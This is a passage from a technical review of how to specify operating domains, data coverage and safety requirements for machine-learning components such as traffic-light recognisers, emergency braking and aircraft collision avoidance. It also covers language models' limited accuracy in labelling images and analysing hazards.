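Here dₖ is the distance between x and xᵢ in parameter k, and wₖ is the width of the kernel in that parameter. The researchers then combine all N kernels into one membership value:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

If each αᵢ is the probability that record i supports the new point, and these events are independent, then α is the probability that at least one record supports it.

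Suppose a car's trial data contain rain at 2, 4 and 6 millimetres per hour, and every kernel has a width of 2. At 5 millimetres per hour, the three kernels give 0.32, 0.88 and 0.88, so the membership value is 1 − 0.68 × 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 0.99. At 12 millimetres, the value is about 0.01.

The widths also come from the data. Let m be the median distance from a record to its nearest neighbour, and gₖ the distance between record i and its own nearest neighbour in parameter k. Then

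wₖ² = (κ − λ) exp(−gₖ/m) + λ, with κ = m² ln N

The constant λ is a tiny lower limit that keeps the calculation stable. With 1,000 records, a record with very close neighbours gets a width of about 2.6 median distances, but one whose nearest neighbour is five median distances away in some parameter gets a width of only about 0.2 in that parameter. A stray record therefore adds very little to the domain, while the kernels of closely spaced records overlap and fill the gaps between them.

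A point belongs to the domain if its membership value α(x) reaches a threshold ζ. To set ζ, the researchers hold back some of the records, calculate their membership values and choose a threshold that should exclude no more than a given share of future records. With 1,000 held-back records and a limit of 10 per cent, ζ is roughly the hundredth-lowest value. The guarantee depends on future records arising in the same way as the held-back ones.

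Engineers may also have points that must lie outside the domain. For these, α has to stay below a second, lower limit. The algorithm takes the forbidden point with the highest membership value, narrows the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeats this until every forbidden point is below the limit.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial domains whose true shape they knew. With 1,000 records in two dimensions, it separated inside from outside points about as well as the best of six established techniques. It was much better than the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all records. One measure is overlap, the area shared by the calculated and true domains divided by the area they cover together. The overlap was 0.775 for the kernels and 0.338 for the hull on a banana-shaped domain, and 0.855 and 0.488 on a domain of two separate blobs.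 On a ring the two were nearly equal (0.892 and 0.898), but the hull covered the hole in the middle, while the kernels' errors lay close to the edges.

The method did worse with sparse data in five dimensions. With the standard widths and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the overlap was at most 0.029, while narrower kernels gave overlaps as high as 0.591. Calibrating the threshold controls how many valid records fall outside the domain, but not how much invalid space falls inside it.

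For a realistic test, the researchers used VCAS and HCAS, the vertical and horizontal parts of preliminary versions of ACAS X, a next-generation collision avoidance system for aircraft. They built the domains from 622,110 recorded states for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS, then checked them with a million test points, some spread evenly over a slightly enlarged parameter range and some close to recorded states. At every threshold, more than 99 per cent of the points that the method accepted were inside the domain, compared with 78.9 per cent of all test points for VCAS and 73.8 per cent for HCAS. With the threshold calibrated to exclude 10 per cent of records, the method recognised only 59.2 per cent of the test points inside the domain for VCAS and 46.1 per cent for HCAS. This is compatible with the 10 per cent limit because the limit applies to states that occur as they do in the recordings,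 and many of the test points lay in parts of the domain that the recordings did not cover.

In another experiment, the researchers removed a region from the VCAS data and declared it forbidden. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of held-out points from that region. The kernels wrongly accepted 4.2 per cent when the algorithm used no information about forbidden points, and 0.55 per cent after it used such points to narrow the kernels.

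A domain of this kind shows where data exist, which is not the same as where the system is safe. Christensen and colleagues point out that dangerous conditions stay inside the domain if they occur in the recordings, while harmless ones stay outside if nobody recorded them. The method therefore cannot tell a rare condition that is missing from the data, such as spring snow in Tokyo, from an impossible one. It also cannot reveal a parameter that nobody measured. If an aircraft records its speed and altitude but not the ice on its wings, flights with and without ice have the same coordinates. Nor can the density of points indicate which parameters matter for safety. The researchers accordingly present the result as one piece of evidence alongside expert analysis. (A runtime monitor could also use the membership value during operation.)

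### Using language models in the search

The kernel method requires numerical parameters, but much of the data developers record is images. Someone has to label the conditions in these images before a team can count how often each occurs. Ünal and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which process both images and text, could do this without special training. They collected ten images for each of their 232 conditions, chosen to show the condition clearly and mostly taken in daylight. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised the intended condition in 73 per cent of the images. GPT-4o reached 72 per cent, Llama 4 Maverick 67 and Molmo 45. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, but images from real driving are likely to be harder.

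GPT-4o recognised only 40 per cent of the conditions when its instructions put them all in one list. In the same series of trials, it recognised 73 per cent when the researchers divided the task among five simulated experts, for example one for weather and one for signs, and had each reason step by step. Ünal and colleagues consider this too unreliable for use in a moving car but adequate for checking routes or data in advance, where people can correct mistakes. A model that misses a quarter of the snowy images in a collection can still show that the collection contains snow. False reports are more of a problem because they can make a collection seem to include conditions it lacks. On a second set of street images with simpler categories, 18 per cent of GPT-4o's detections and 29 per cent of Gemini's were wrong.

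Language models can also propose hazards. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial hazard analyses and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. In every case, a car produced drive force when it should not have, but the road, weather, speeds and other traffic varied. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 against the engineers' texts. When the prompt included three worked examples from the remaining cases, the models scored between 0.956 and 0.999 for naming the people at risk. The best score for describing how the fault leads to an accident in the given situation was 0.200.

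The models often left out road curves, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic, which a team searching for situations needs. In one case, the engineers described a car that accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's output described a straight road and mentioned neither the slope nor the distance. The scenario printed in the paper includes the distance but not the slope, so the model's input may have omitted the slope too.

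The models were also poor at grading risk. ISO 26262 grades hazards from A to D if they need special safety measures, and QM if they need only ordinary quality management. Even the best model, GPT-5.5, scored only 0.261 out of 1 on macro-F1, which gives each grade equal weight, and a few simple rules did better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, the share of grade A to C hazards that they wrongly dismissed as QM rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are better suited to exploring hazards than to assessing them. The models probably need close supervision in exploring hazards too, since they scored low on describing accidents.

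Siddique cites similar earlier results. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA. Qi and colleagues had four models carry out hazard and operability studies, a method from the process industry, and judged 19 to 37 per cent of the resulting scenarios valid. By contrast, *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy when models completed individual tasks within analyses that engineers had already built.

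Conventional software can make a model's search more systematic. In the tool that Tetteh and colleagues built, a program creates an empty field for every combination of controller, command and the four ways a command can be unsafe. The model has to fill each field or explain why it does not apply. But the model also writes the list of controllers and commands, and it does this without a grid. If it omits a controller, the program creates no fields for that controller, and the finished table still looks complete.

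A draft from a model may also narrow what people look for. Siddique argues that engineers who start from such a draft tend to adopt its categories, spend their time checking what it contains, and doubt any hazard they find that is missing from it. He estimates, without measurements, that checking would take 60 to 70 per cent of their effort. He prefers that people analyse the system first and then ask the model to find gaps, or that people and the model work separately and a lead analyst merges the results.

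Even a mediocre model can be useful if it works separately from the engineers. Suppose engineers find 70 per cent of the relevant hazards and a model finds 40 per cent. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 per cent and find 82 per cent. If the model finds only hazards that the engineers have also found, the total stays at 70 per cent. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) therefore proposes judging such tools by what people and models detect together, and predicts that a model's errors will be largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. That is plausible for hazards that a tired engineer overlooks, but less plausible for hazards missing from the standards and incident reports that both the engineers and the model have learned from.

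## Choosing which conditions to specify and how finely to combine them

The search for situations can produce a hundred candidate attributes, and no team can collect data for every combination. Developers have to decide which attributes to write down, how finely to divide their values, and which combinations need their own data.

### Eight kinds of candidate attribute

AIST sorts the candidates into eight kinds, listed roughly from those that usually need explicit treatment to those that usually don't.

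1. Differences that change the correct output. For a recogniser of handwritten digits, these are the ten digits, and for the traffic-light recogniser they are green, yellow and red.
2. Differences that leave the output unchanged but that the specification mentions. If it says that a car must avoid pedestrians, bicycles and crossing cars, each of these becomes a separate value, even if the car responds to all of them in the same way.
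3. Conditions that are likely to affect performance to very different degrees, such as weather, day or night, light from behind or in front, and speed of movement.
4. Differences that don't affect the correct output but that a model may learn as separate things. Horizontal and vertical traffic lights are one example, and the different ways in which people from different countries write the figure 1 are another.
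5. Properties for which it is hard to define a procedure that collects data evenly. AIST gives no example, but signals partly hidden by lorries would fit, since nobody can plan a route that passes a fixed share of them.
6. Differences that people notice easily although none of the descriptions above applies, such as the species of an animal. The paint colour of a signal housing belongs here.
7. Differences that people can't put into words but that a random sample captures. Nobody can list every way of writing an 8. But people don't choose their style deliberately, so a large random sample should contain the styles in their usual proportions.
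8. Differences that software can easily generate, for example by shifting, rotating or enlarging an image or changing its colours within set limits.

A team almost has to write down the correct outputs, because the people who label the images need them. Objects that the specification mentions need their own values, because the team will later have to show that its data include those objects. Fog and backlight belong on the list because errors on foggy or backlit images barely change an average over all images.

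Styles of writing an 8 have no names, so nobody could label images by style, and random sampling has to cover the styles instead. Tracking rotation is also of little use when a program can rotate every image by every permitted angle. AIST says in its earlier editions that leaving these two kinds of variation to learning is often reasonable, and in the fourth edition that it is almost certainly appropriate.

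That wording is a little too confident, because both kinds come with a caveat. A random sample helps only if it comes from the right population. For example, a million 8s written by Japanese schoolchildren may not include the styles common in Germany. Software can also change an image so much that its label becomes false. If a program shifts the colours until a yellow lamp looks red but keeps the label "yellow", the model learns to report yellow for a red signal.

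AIST makes no general recommendation for the differences in the middle of the list, such as signal orientation, partly hidden signals and housing paint. It does say that developers who want to recognise every national style of handwritten digit must deliberately include each style in the training and test data, even if the functional specification doesn't mention those styles.

### Risk, application and trial results

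The first factor AIST has developers weigh is risk. A car can drive into cross traffic because a red signal is partly hidden, but probably not because of an unusual paint colour. The type of application also matters, because a difference that is irrelevant in one product can be essential in another. Developers of a program that reads handwritten postcodes don't need to record the writer's sex, but developers of one that scores job applicants do need to record the applicant's, because they have to show that the program treats men and women fairly.

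Trials can show which differences cause a model to perform poorly. AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022) applies the guideline to five fictional products. In its driving example, the team examines the distribution of data in an existing dataset and trains several candidate models before beginning the problem domain analysis.

A small trial is only weak evidence of a low error rate, however. A trial model that reads all 50 images of horizontal signals correctly could still have an error rate of 6 per cent on such signals, since a model with that rate would get 50 in a row right about one time in 20. The team would need about 300 images without an error to rule out an error rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence.

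The main weakness of AIST's rule is that it has no thresholds, so two competent teams could apply it to the same list and choose different attributes, and neither could show that the other was wrong. The kinds also overlap. AIST uses day and night as an example of both conditions that affect performance and differences that a model may learn separately. The rule also doesn't account for how much data each additional attribute will require.

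A rough estimate can make such judgements easier to compare. If a condition occurs in a share p of all images and raises the error rate from e₀ to e₁, it adds

p × (e₁ − e₀)

errors per image. Suppose the recogniser normally misreads 0.1 per cent of signals, but 10 per cent in snow, and that it snows on 1.5 days a year. Snow then adds 0.0041 × 0.099 ≈ 0.0004 errors per image, which raises the total number of errors by about 40 per cent. If one housing in ten has an unusual colour and the error rate for these is 0.12 per cent, paint raises the total by only 2 per cent. The team can then multiply each result by the harm that an error would do.

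The error rates in this calculation are guesses, so the result isn't conclusive. But two engineers who disagree about snow can use it to see whether they disagree about how often it snows or about how poorly the model will perform in snow.

### How attributes multiply

Three colours, two times of day and six kinds of weather gave 36 combinations for the traffic-light recogniser. Suppose the team adds the following attributes:

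- orientation of the signal: vertical or horizontal
- backlight: the sun is behind the signal, or it is not
- view: clear or partly hidden
- distance: near, medium or far

The number of combinations rises to 36 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 864. If the team wants 1,000 images of each, it needs 864,000 images instead of 36,000. AIST recommends treating every combination as a separate case if there are at most 10 to 20, and elsewhere considers a few dozen manageable.

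In AIST's shop example, a single attribute, whether there is a local event, doubles the number of combinations from 700 to 1,400. The earlier editions may have given the wrong total because they left this attribute out of the count.

If the shop records one sales figure for each of the seven times of day, it will have 7,665 figures after three years. That is an average of 11 for each of 700 combinations, but only 5.5 if the shop includes local events, which doubles the combinations to 1,400. The figures would be spread unevenly, so many combinations would have none. But if the shop leaves out local events, it may treat the crowds from a street festival as normal Saturday trade.

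Dividing values more finely, like adding attributes, increases the number of combinations. Using six distances instead of three would double it again. Attributes such as distance don't come in separate values, so someone has to divide them into ranges first, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) gives the example of a 20-year-old car that has travelled 150,000 miles and was last inspected 168 days ago. Hardly any other car will match all three figures exactly, so developers need ranges to count such combinations usefully.

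The best places to divide a range are where the task changes. In images from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a lamp 30 centimetres across is 12 pixels wide at 50 metres but only 4 pixels wide at 150 metres. If errors in trials increase sharply when the lamp is less than 6 pixels wide, which happens beyond 100 metres, the team learns more from a boundary at 100 metres than from one at 75.

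### Impossible and rare combinations

Some combinations never occur. The sun can't be behind a signal at night, which rules out 216 of the 864 combinations and leaves 648. Combinations of backlight with rain or fog have to stay, because the sun can shine through thin fog or a gap in the clouds.

AIST recommends that developers write down the impossible combinations after listing the attributes. If the team added the four seasons to the original 864 combinations, there would be 3,456. For Tokyo, it would drop the 144 combinations with snow in summer and keep the 144 with snow in spring. The team would need weather records to decide this, since a year's images may show neither.

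AIST excludes both situations that never occur and situations so rare that guaranteeing correct operation would be impractical. It would be better to record the two separately. A backlit signal at night contradicts the definition of backlight, so nobody needs to plan for it. Summer snow in Tokyo is only very unlikely, and hail on a July afternoon can look much like it. A team that excludes such an unlikely situation accepts a risk or narrows the operating domain, and still has to consider what the car should do if the situation arises.

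Mistakes in the list of exclusions are hard to notice. If someone wrongly declares spring snow impossible, the team stops looking for images of it, and every later check for missing data passes without them.

### Pairwise and three-way coverage

Even 648 combinations are too many for most teams. AIST therefore borrows a method from software testing in which developers cover every small combination of values instead of every complete one. For example, a photograph of a red signal in daytime rain counts towards "red signal in rain", "red signal by day" and "rain by day".

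Under pairwise coverage, every possible pair of values from two different attributes must occur in at least one case. The seven attributes of the traffic-light example have 165 such pairs, or 164 without the impossible pair of night and backlight. The attributes with the most values set a lower bound on the number of cases. Weather has six values and signal colour has three, which makes 18 pairs. Each case contains exactly one of these pairs, so the team needs at least 18 cases.

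In this example, 18 cases are also enough. Each cell of the following table is one case, and together the cells contain all 164 possible pairs. Signals are in clear view and not backlit unless otherwise noted in the cell.

| | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | night, near, vertical | day, medium, horizontal, backlit, partly hidden | day, far, vertical |
| **Cloud** | day, medium, vertical, partly hidden | night, far, horizontal | day, near, vertical, backlit |
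| **Light rain** | day, far, horizontal, backlit | day, near, vertical | night, medium, vertical, partly hidden |
| **Heavy rain** | night, near, horizontal, partly hidden | day, medium, vertical, backlit | day, far, vertical |
| **Snow** | day, medium, vertical | night, far, vertical, partly hidden | day, near, horizontal, backlit |
| **Fog** | day, far, vertical, backlit, partly hidden | day, near, horizontal | night, medium, vertical |

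The table includes red signals at night, heavy rain at night and red signals in heavy rain, but never all three together. A car that misses a red signal on a dark, wet road could easily kill someone. The table even lacks a red signal on a clear night, which is common.

Rearranging the table can't solve this problem. Any pairwise set of 18 cases includes each pair of weather and colour exactly once, either by day or by night, so it contains exactly half of the 36 combinations of colour, time and weather.

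Three-way coverage requires every combination of values of any three attributes. The three attributes with the most values are weather, colour and distance, so the team needs at least 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 cases. At least one must include a red signal in heavy rain at night. But in a set of exactly 54 cases, a distant red signal in heavy rain occurs only once, so the set includes it by day or at night, but not both. In general, t-way coverage needs at least as many cases as the product of the numbers of values of the t attributes with the most values, and some sets of attributes need more.

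Another attribute with two values would double the 864 combinations to 1,728, but the minimum for pairwise coverage would stay at 18. Dividing the weather into twelve kinds instead of six would double both the number of combinations and the pairwise minimum. The shop needs at least 7 × 5 = 35 cases for pairwise coverage and 7 × 5 × 5 = 175 for three-way coverage, with or without local events. A team that relies on pairwise coverage can therefore specify many attributes if each has few values, but long lists of values require many more cases.

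The team can also cover the most dangerous combinations more thoroughly than the rest. AIST suggests pairing each important combination of risk factors with every value of every other attribute. For a red signal in heavy rain at night, backlight is impossible, so the remaining attributes are distance, orientation and view. Three extra cases, one for each distance, are enough if they also vary the orientation and the view. This brings the total to 21, compared with 54 for full three-way coverage. The team can also set stricter rules for some risks than for others. But this works only for dangers that the hazard analysis has already identified.

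A program that generates the cases needs the list of impossible pairs before it starts. Without the list, it could produce a backlit yellow signal on a foggy night, even though the sun can't be behind a signal at night. If the team then deletes this case from a set of 18, it also loses the only case with a yellow signal in fog.

Small sets of cases are also riskier in machine learning than in ordinary software testing. In ordinary software, a single test may be enough to show that two settings work together. A model needs many images of each case, because the images differ in all the ways that the developers left to learning. AIST points out that developers use the cases to train the model as well as to test it. In the table, every red signal in heavy rain is far away, and the only partly hidden red signal appears in light rain at night. A model trained only on these cases could learn such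 coincidences as rules. The data must therefore include at least the 18 cases, and the rest should be much more varied.

### Measuring the coverage of a collection

Most teams start with a collection of images rather than an empty list, so they need to measure what it already covers. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the t-way coverage of a data set D as

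CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

where Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations that occur in the data and Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones. The 18 cases in the table have a pairwise coverage of 164/164 = 1. For colour, time and weather, their three-way coverage is 18/36 = 0.5.

Impossible combinations don't count in the denominator. Without this rule, the table would score 164/165 and no collection could reach 1. But the rule also lets a team raise its score by declaring a difficult combination impossible.

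A second measure compares two data sets, such as the training data S and the test data T:

SDCCᵗ = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

This is the share of combinations in the test data that are missing from the training data. It ranges from 0, when the training data contain all of them, to 1, when they contain none. If a team trained the recogniser on the 18 cases and tested it on all 36 combinations of colour, time and weather, the share would be 0 for pairs of these attributes and 0.5 for triples. Engineers can also use data from operation as T to check whether the vehicle meets combinations that were missing in training.

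Both measures record only whether a combination occurs. One photograph of a red signal in fog counts as much as a thousand, so a team also has to set a minimum number of images for each combination.

*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* cites earlier work in which a data set with greater coverage produced a better model. The paper applies the comparison to active learning, a technique for choosing which data to label next. For the recogniser, the team could look for unlabelled images with combinations missing from the labelled collection. This would be easy for time and weather, which the team can get from the vehicle's log, but harder for partly hidden signals, because someone has to look at the image first.

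*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* mentions published criticism of coverage measures for deep learning, but argues that they predict errors better after metric learning, in which a model learns a measure of similarity from the data. The drawback for safety work is that people can understand a gap such as "no red signals on rainy nights" but not a gap in a learned measure of similarity.

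*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) describes an experiment with an object detector and COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The researchers arranged properties such as age group in an ontology and selected images so that every combination of two, three or four properties occurred. They repeated the selection at random, using the same number of images each time. The test data covered the ontology fairly evenly and resembled the training data less as the number of properties per combination increased.

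Strict coverage therefore makes the test harder but the overall score less meaningful. If a third of the test images show children but only a twentieth of the people on the road are children, accuracy on the test doesn't predict accuracy in traffic.

### Rare cases and natural frequencies

AIST calls a data set uniform if each situation occurs in it as often as it does in operation. Models generally predict best on average when they learn from such data. But for rare situations, uniform data sets have to be enormous. If snow falls on 1.5 days a year, a team that samples evenly over the year needs

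1,000 × 365 / 1.5 ≈ 243,000

images to get 1,000 with snow. The number grows quickly for combinations. If one image in 30 shows a yellow signal, 1,000 yellow signals in snow require about 7.3 million images.

AIST therefore allows a larger share of snow images for the car than the climate would produce. The car must stop at red lights in snow, however rarely it snows. AIST comes to the opposite conclusion for the shop, which can accept a bad forecast on a snowy day. A model that gives too much weight to one or two snowy days may predict sales less well on all the others and reduce average profit. Where fairness matters, the choice depends on the kind of fairness people want.

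Deliberate collection takes much less effort than sampling all year. A team could send out a car whenever it snows and take 1,000 images in a day, but they would all show the same snowfall. It could also go to northern Japan, where snow is common. But many signals there are vertical so that less snow settles on them, while most signals in Tokyo are horizontal. The team might collect thousands of snow images but hardly any of horizontal signals. A pairwise check would reveal this gap if the list of conditions includes signal orientation.

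Changing the proportions in the training data can also change how the model classifies ambiguous images. Suppose the team uses equal numbers of green, yellow and red signals, although only one real signal in 30 is yellow. The model then learns to treat yellow as ten times as common as it is. When a distant lamp could be either red or yellow, the model will be more likely to report yellow, and mistaking red for yellow is more dangerous than the reverse. Engineers can correct for this by adjusting the model's output to the real frequencies, if they know them.

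In testing, the conflict is easier to resolve, because engineers can use a data set with many rare cases and weight the results afterwards. Suppose half of the test images show snow, and the recogniser reads 96 per cent of these correctly and 99.8 per cent of the others. The plain average is 97.9 per cent. Weighted by how often it snows, the result is 99.78 per cent, which is the better estimate for a whole year. The figure for snow alone shows whether the car is safe to drive in snow, and a small uniform sample could not have measured it reliably. (How accurate the model has to be in each case is a separate decision.)

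AIST recommends estimating the amount of data for each case in advance, based on how often the case is likely to occur. It also has developers consider how much emphasizing rare cases more strongly will weaken the model elsewhere. If they can't get enough data for a case, they may relax the coverage rule, for example by requiring only "snow at night" instead of "yellow signal in snow at night". They then have to record the original case and check it separately when they test the whole system. This delays the check until a late stage, when problems are most expensive to fix, but the team knows what to look for.

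### Checking the variation left to learning

AIST expects the traffic-light images to reflect the variation left to learning by including the types of signal found in each prefecture, at various heights and on various roads. It also describes a cat recogniser whose developers leave the breed to learning. They don't need a quota for each breed, but they can't train the model only on calico cats.

The first safeguard is the collection plan, which sets out where, when and for how long the team will collect data. A plan that covers 20 districts over a full year will capture much variation that nobody has listed. The team should also record what it did to avoid bias, because the images don't show which districts the drivers left out.

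The team can then check the result by labelling the paint colour in a random sample of 400 images instead of all 100,000. That sample is enough to estimate each colour's share to within about 5 percentage points. This is one reason leaving an attribute to learning takes less work than specifying it. Attributes that the team considered and rejected are good candidates for such a check because they already have names.

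AIST recommends checking the distribution within each case as well as across the whole collection, because an even overall distribution can hide an uneven one within a case. Suppose 30 per cent of all the housings in the collection are brown, but only 5 per cent of those in images of red signals on rainy nights. Those images may all come from a single drive along one road. The model would then have been trained on the most dangerous case in only one setting.

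Correlations between an unlisted attribute and the correct output are even more dangerous. If most of the brown housings in the data show a red lamp, the model can learn to predict a red lamp from the brown paint, just as a well-known classifier used snow to tell wolves from huskies. For demanding applications, AIST suggests looking for such correlations with feature extraction, in which software converts each image into a set of numerical features. Developers can also write down the distribution they expect for an unlisted attribute and analyse how the data differ from it.

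AIST acknowledges that checking the rejected candidates can't reveal attributes nobody thought of. Testing the trained model sometimes can, because engineers can examine which parts of an image influence its output. If covering the housing but not the lamps changes the reported colour, the model depends on something other than the lamps, and the team has probably found another attribute to write down.

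## Setting requirements on learned behaviour

Once developers have chosen their cases, they have to decide how well the model must perform in them. They can state how many pedestrians a detector may miss, at what distance and in what conditions, even though nobody can write the rule for recognising a pedestrian. They can also forbid outputs that can't be right, such as labelling a traffic light as red and green at once.

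### From hazards to measurable limits

In AMLAS, a method developed by Hawkins and colleagues, developers start from the hazards the component could contribute to, then write at least two kinds of requirement. Performance requirements set limits on measured results, such as the share of people detected. Robustness requirements specify the variation the model must handle, such as changes in lighting or in a person's pose. Both must concern outputs that the hazard analysis has linked to safety, so a target for general accuracy is not enough.

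One reason is that errors of the same kind can differ greatly in the harm they do. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a 40 mph sign, which is less dangerous to misread as 30 than as 70. Suppose two models each misread 1 per cent of these signs, one always as 30 and the other always as 70. Both are equally accurate, but only the second makes the car speed. Developers could set a separate, much lower limit for misreadings that raise the speed.

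Reducing one kind of error tends to increase another. A pedestrian detector that reported a person in every image would never miss anyone, but it would make the car brake constantly. Developers therefore need to set limits on both misses and false alarms.

How strict the limits must be depends on the rest of the system. Hawkins and colleagues allow less strict limits for the component if another sensor provides a backup or a person can step in, though people who supervise a machine may trust it too much. They refer developers to existing systems, standards and the judgement of experts and users to determine the acceptable level of risk. Their guidance contains sample thresholds, including at least 93 per cent accuracy in detecting people, but no calculation deriving that figure from a level of risk.

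### SMIRK: a worked safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system, and published the complete safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe for a particular use. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a model checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, the car brakes with full force. The operating domain is deliberately limited to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

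The system requirement is that the car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In a hazard workshop, the team identified two ways of violating it. The model can miss a pedestrian, in which case someone may die, but the driver can still brake. The car can also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver can do nothing about it. The team therefore set limits on both errors.

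It tested them on 208,884 simulated images not used in training. The table gives results for the model alone and with a check that rejects objects unlike those in the training data.

| Requirement | Limit | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
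| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The model also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres. To meet the robustness requirements, it must recognise people of any size and appearance in any upright pose, but the requirements do not cover someone who has fallen over in the road. The team added size and appearance only after a formal inspection of the requirements document.

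The hazards determined what the team measured, but not most of the numbers. The team took the four-second threshold from an earlier system and checked it against braking distances. At 70 km/h a car travels 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre limit. The 93 per cent came from the sample in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues then checked in trials that it was workable for SMIRK, but that does not show that missing 7 per cent is safe.

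Small differences in wording also affect whether the detector passes. The written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1 per cent of five-image sequences, but the team tested against 3 per cent. With the check on, the detector passes at 3 per cent but would fail at 1 per cent. The figures in the first row are shares of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector could score at most 96.3 per cent. Of the images that show a pedestrian, the model found 99.9 per cent alone and 98.0 per cent with the check.

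The model met the limit on false detections only with the check, since it sometimes mistook a pyramid for a person. But the check also rejected real pedestrians. The test images show three figures that were not in the training data: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Adding the check caused 2,762 more misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. Each figure appears in about 29,000 images at that distance, so the complete detector missed roughly 9 per cent of the construction worker's images. That is above the 7 per cent limit, although the average across the three figures is 3.2 per cent.

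Borg and colleagues singled out children as the most difficult group and showed that the detector met the limits for them. They also recorded a weakness with partly hidden pedestrians. The model missed 16 per cent of them on its own and 22 per cent with the check. These pedestrians appear in only 0.5 per cent of the images, so they hardly affect the totals. Borg and colleagues conclude in the safety case that the detector meets all requirements. It does on average, at least with the 3 per cent limit, but a team that wants the same protection for construction workers or half-hidden people has to apply the limit to each group separately.

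The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with other objects. The car braked for every pedestrian, at the first possible moment, and never for an object. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and had hardly slowed down when it hit them. A stricter requirement on the detector would not have helped. The developers would have to lower the speed, start braking earlier or accept that the system can't prevent this collision.

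The results on ghost braking are weaker evidence than those on missed pedestrians, because the only objects the team placed in the simulator were simple shapes such as cones and cubes. Real country roads contain deer, scarecrows and road signs.

### Calculating the limit from a safety target

Aviation regulators publish acceptable probabilities for failures of different severities, so engineers have a number to start from. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) uses such a number to calculate how often a model may miss an object in a single image.

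The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are the main protection, so a malfunction of the warning counts as minor, and its acceptable probability is 10⁻³ per flight hour. The safety assessment divides this among the parts of the system, which leaves the learned component an acceptable probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation of failing to confirm a sign that is there.

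The component examines 12 images on each approach and confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least six. It fails if the model misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent of each other, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = C(12,7) p⁷(1 − p)⁵ + C(12,8) p⁸(1 − p)⁴ + … + C(12,12) p¹²

where C(12,i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.000047, and the remaining terms bring the total to 0.00005. This is a quarter of the permitted 0.0002. The failure probability reaches the limit at p ≈ 0.124, so Pai requires the model to miss the sign in at most 10 per cent of images, which leaves a margin.

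A model that misses the sign in one image in ten therefore seems good enough for a system that may fail only once in 5,000 approaches. The rule for confirming a sign matters as much as the model. The model could miss the sign in about 17 per cent of images if the component needed five detections, but only about 8 per cent if it needed seven. Requiring fewer detections also produces more false warnings, a problem Pai leaves for future work.

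The calculation depends heavily on the misses being independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not. The 12 images show the same sign on the same approach, so fog that hides it in one image probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, where the model detects the sign in either all 12 images or none, a miss rate of 10 per cent means that the warning fails on 10 per cent of approaches, about 2,000 times as often as the formula predicts.

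Pai argues that engineers may still use the formula to set the requirement, as long as they don't use it to prove that the finished component meets the safety target. This is reasonable for a first estimate, but a model can meet the requirement for single images and still fall far short of the safety target. Suppose fog affects 5 per cent of approaches, and the model misses the sign in every image taken in fog and in 5 per cent of other images. Its overall miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75 per cent, which meets the requirement. Yet the warning fails on at least 5 per cent of approaches, 250 times the limit. Pai keeps the limit for the whole component as a separate requirement, and tests on complete approaches would reveal the failure if the engineers included enough approaches in fog.

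### Using human performance as the standard

Neither calculation determines how much fog or blur a model should handle. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose using people as the standard, so that a change to an image should not affect the model if it does not affect what people recognise.

They first needed a common scale, which they call visual change, for changes as different as frost and blur. It is 0 if people can't see the change or if the change improves the image. Otherwise it is 1 − VIF, where VIF is an established measure of how much of the original visual information remains. An image that keeps 16 per cent of its information by this measure has a visual change of 0.84.

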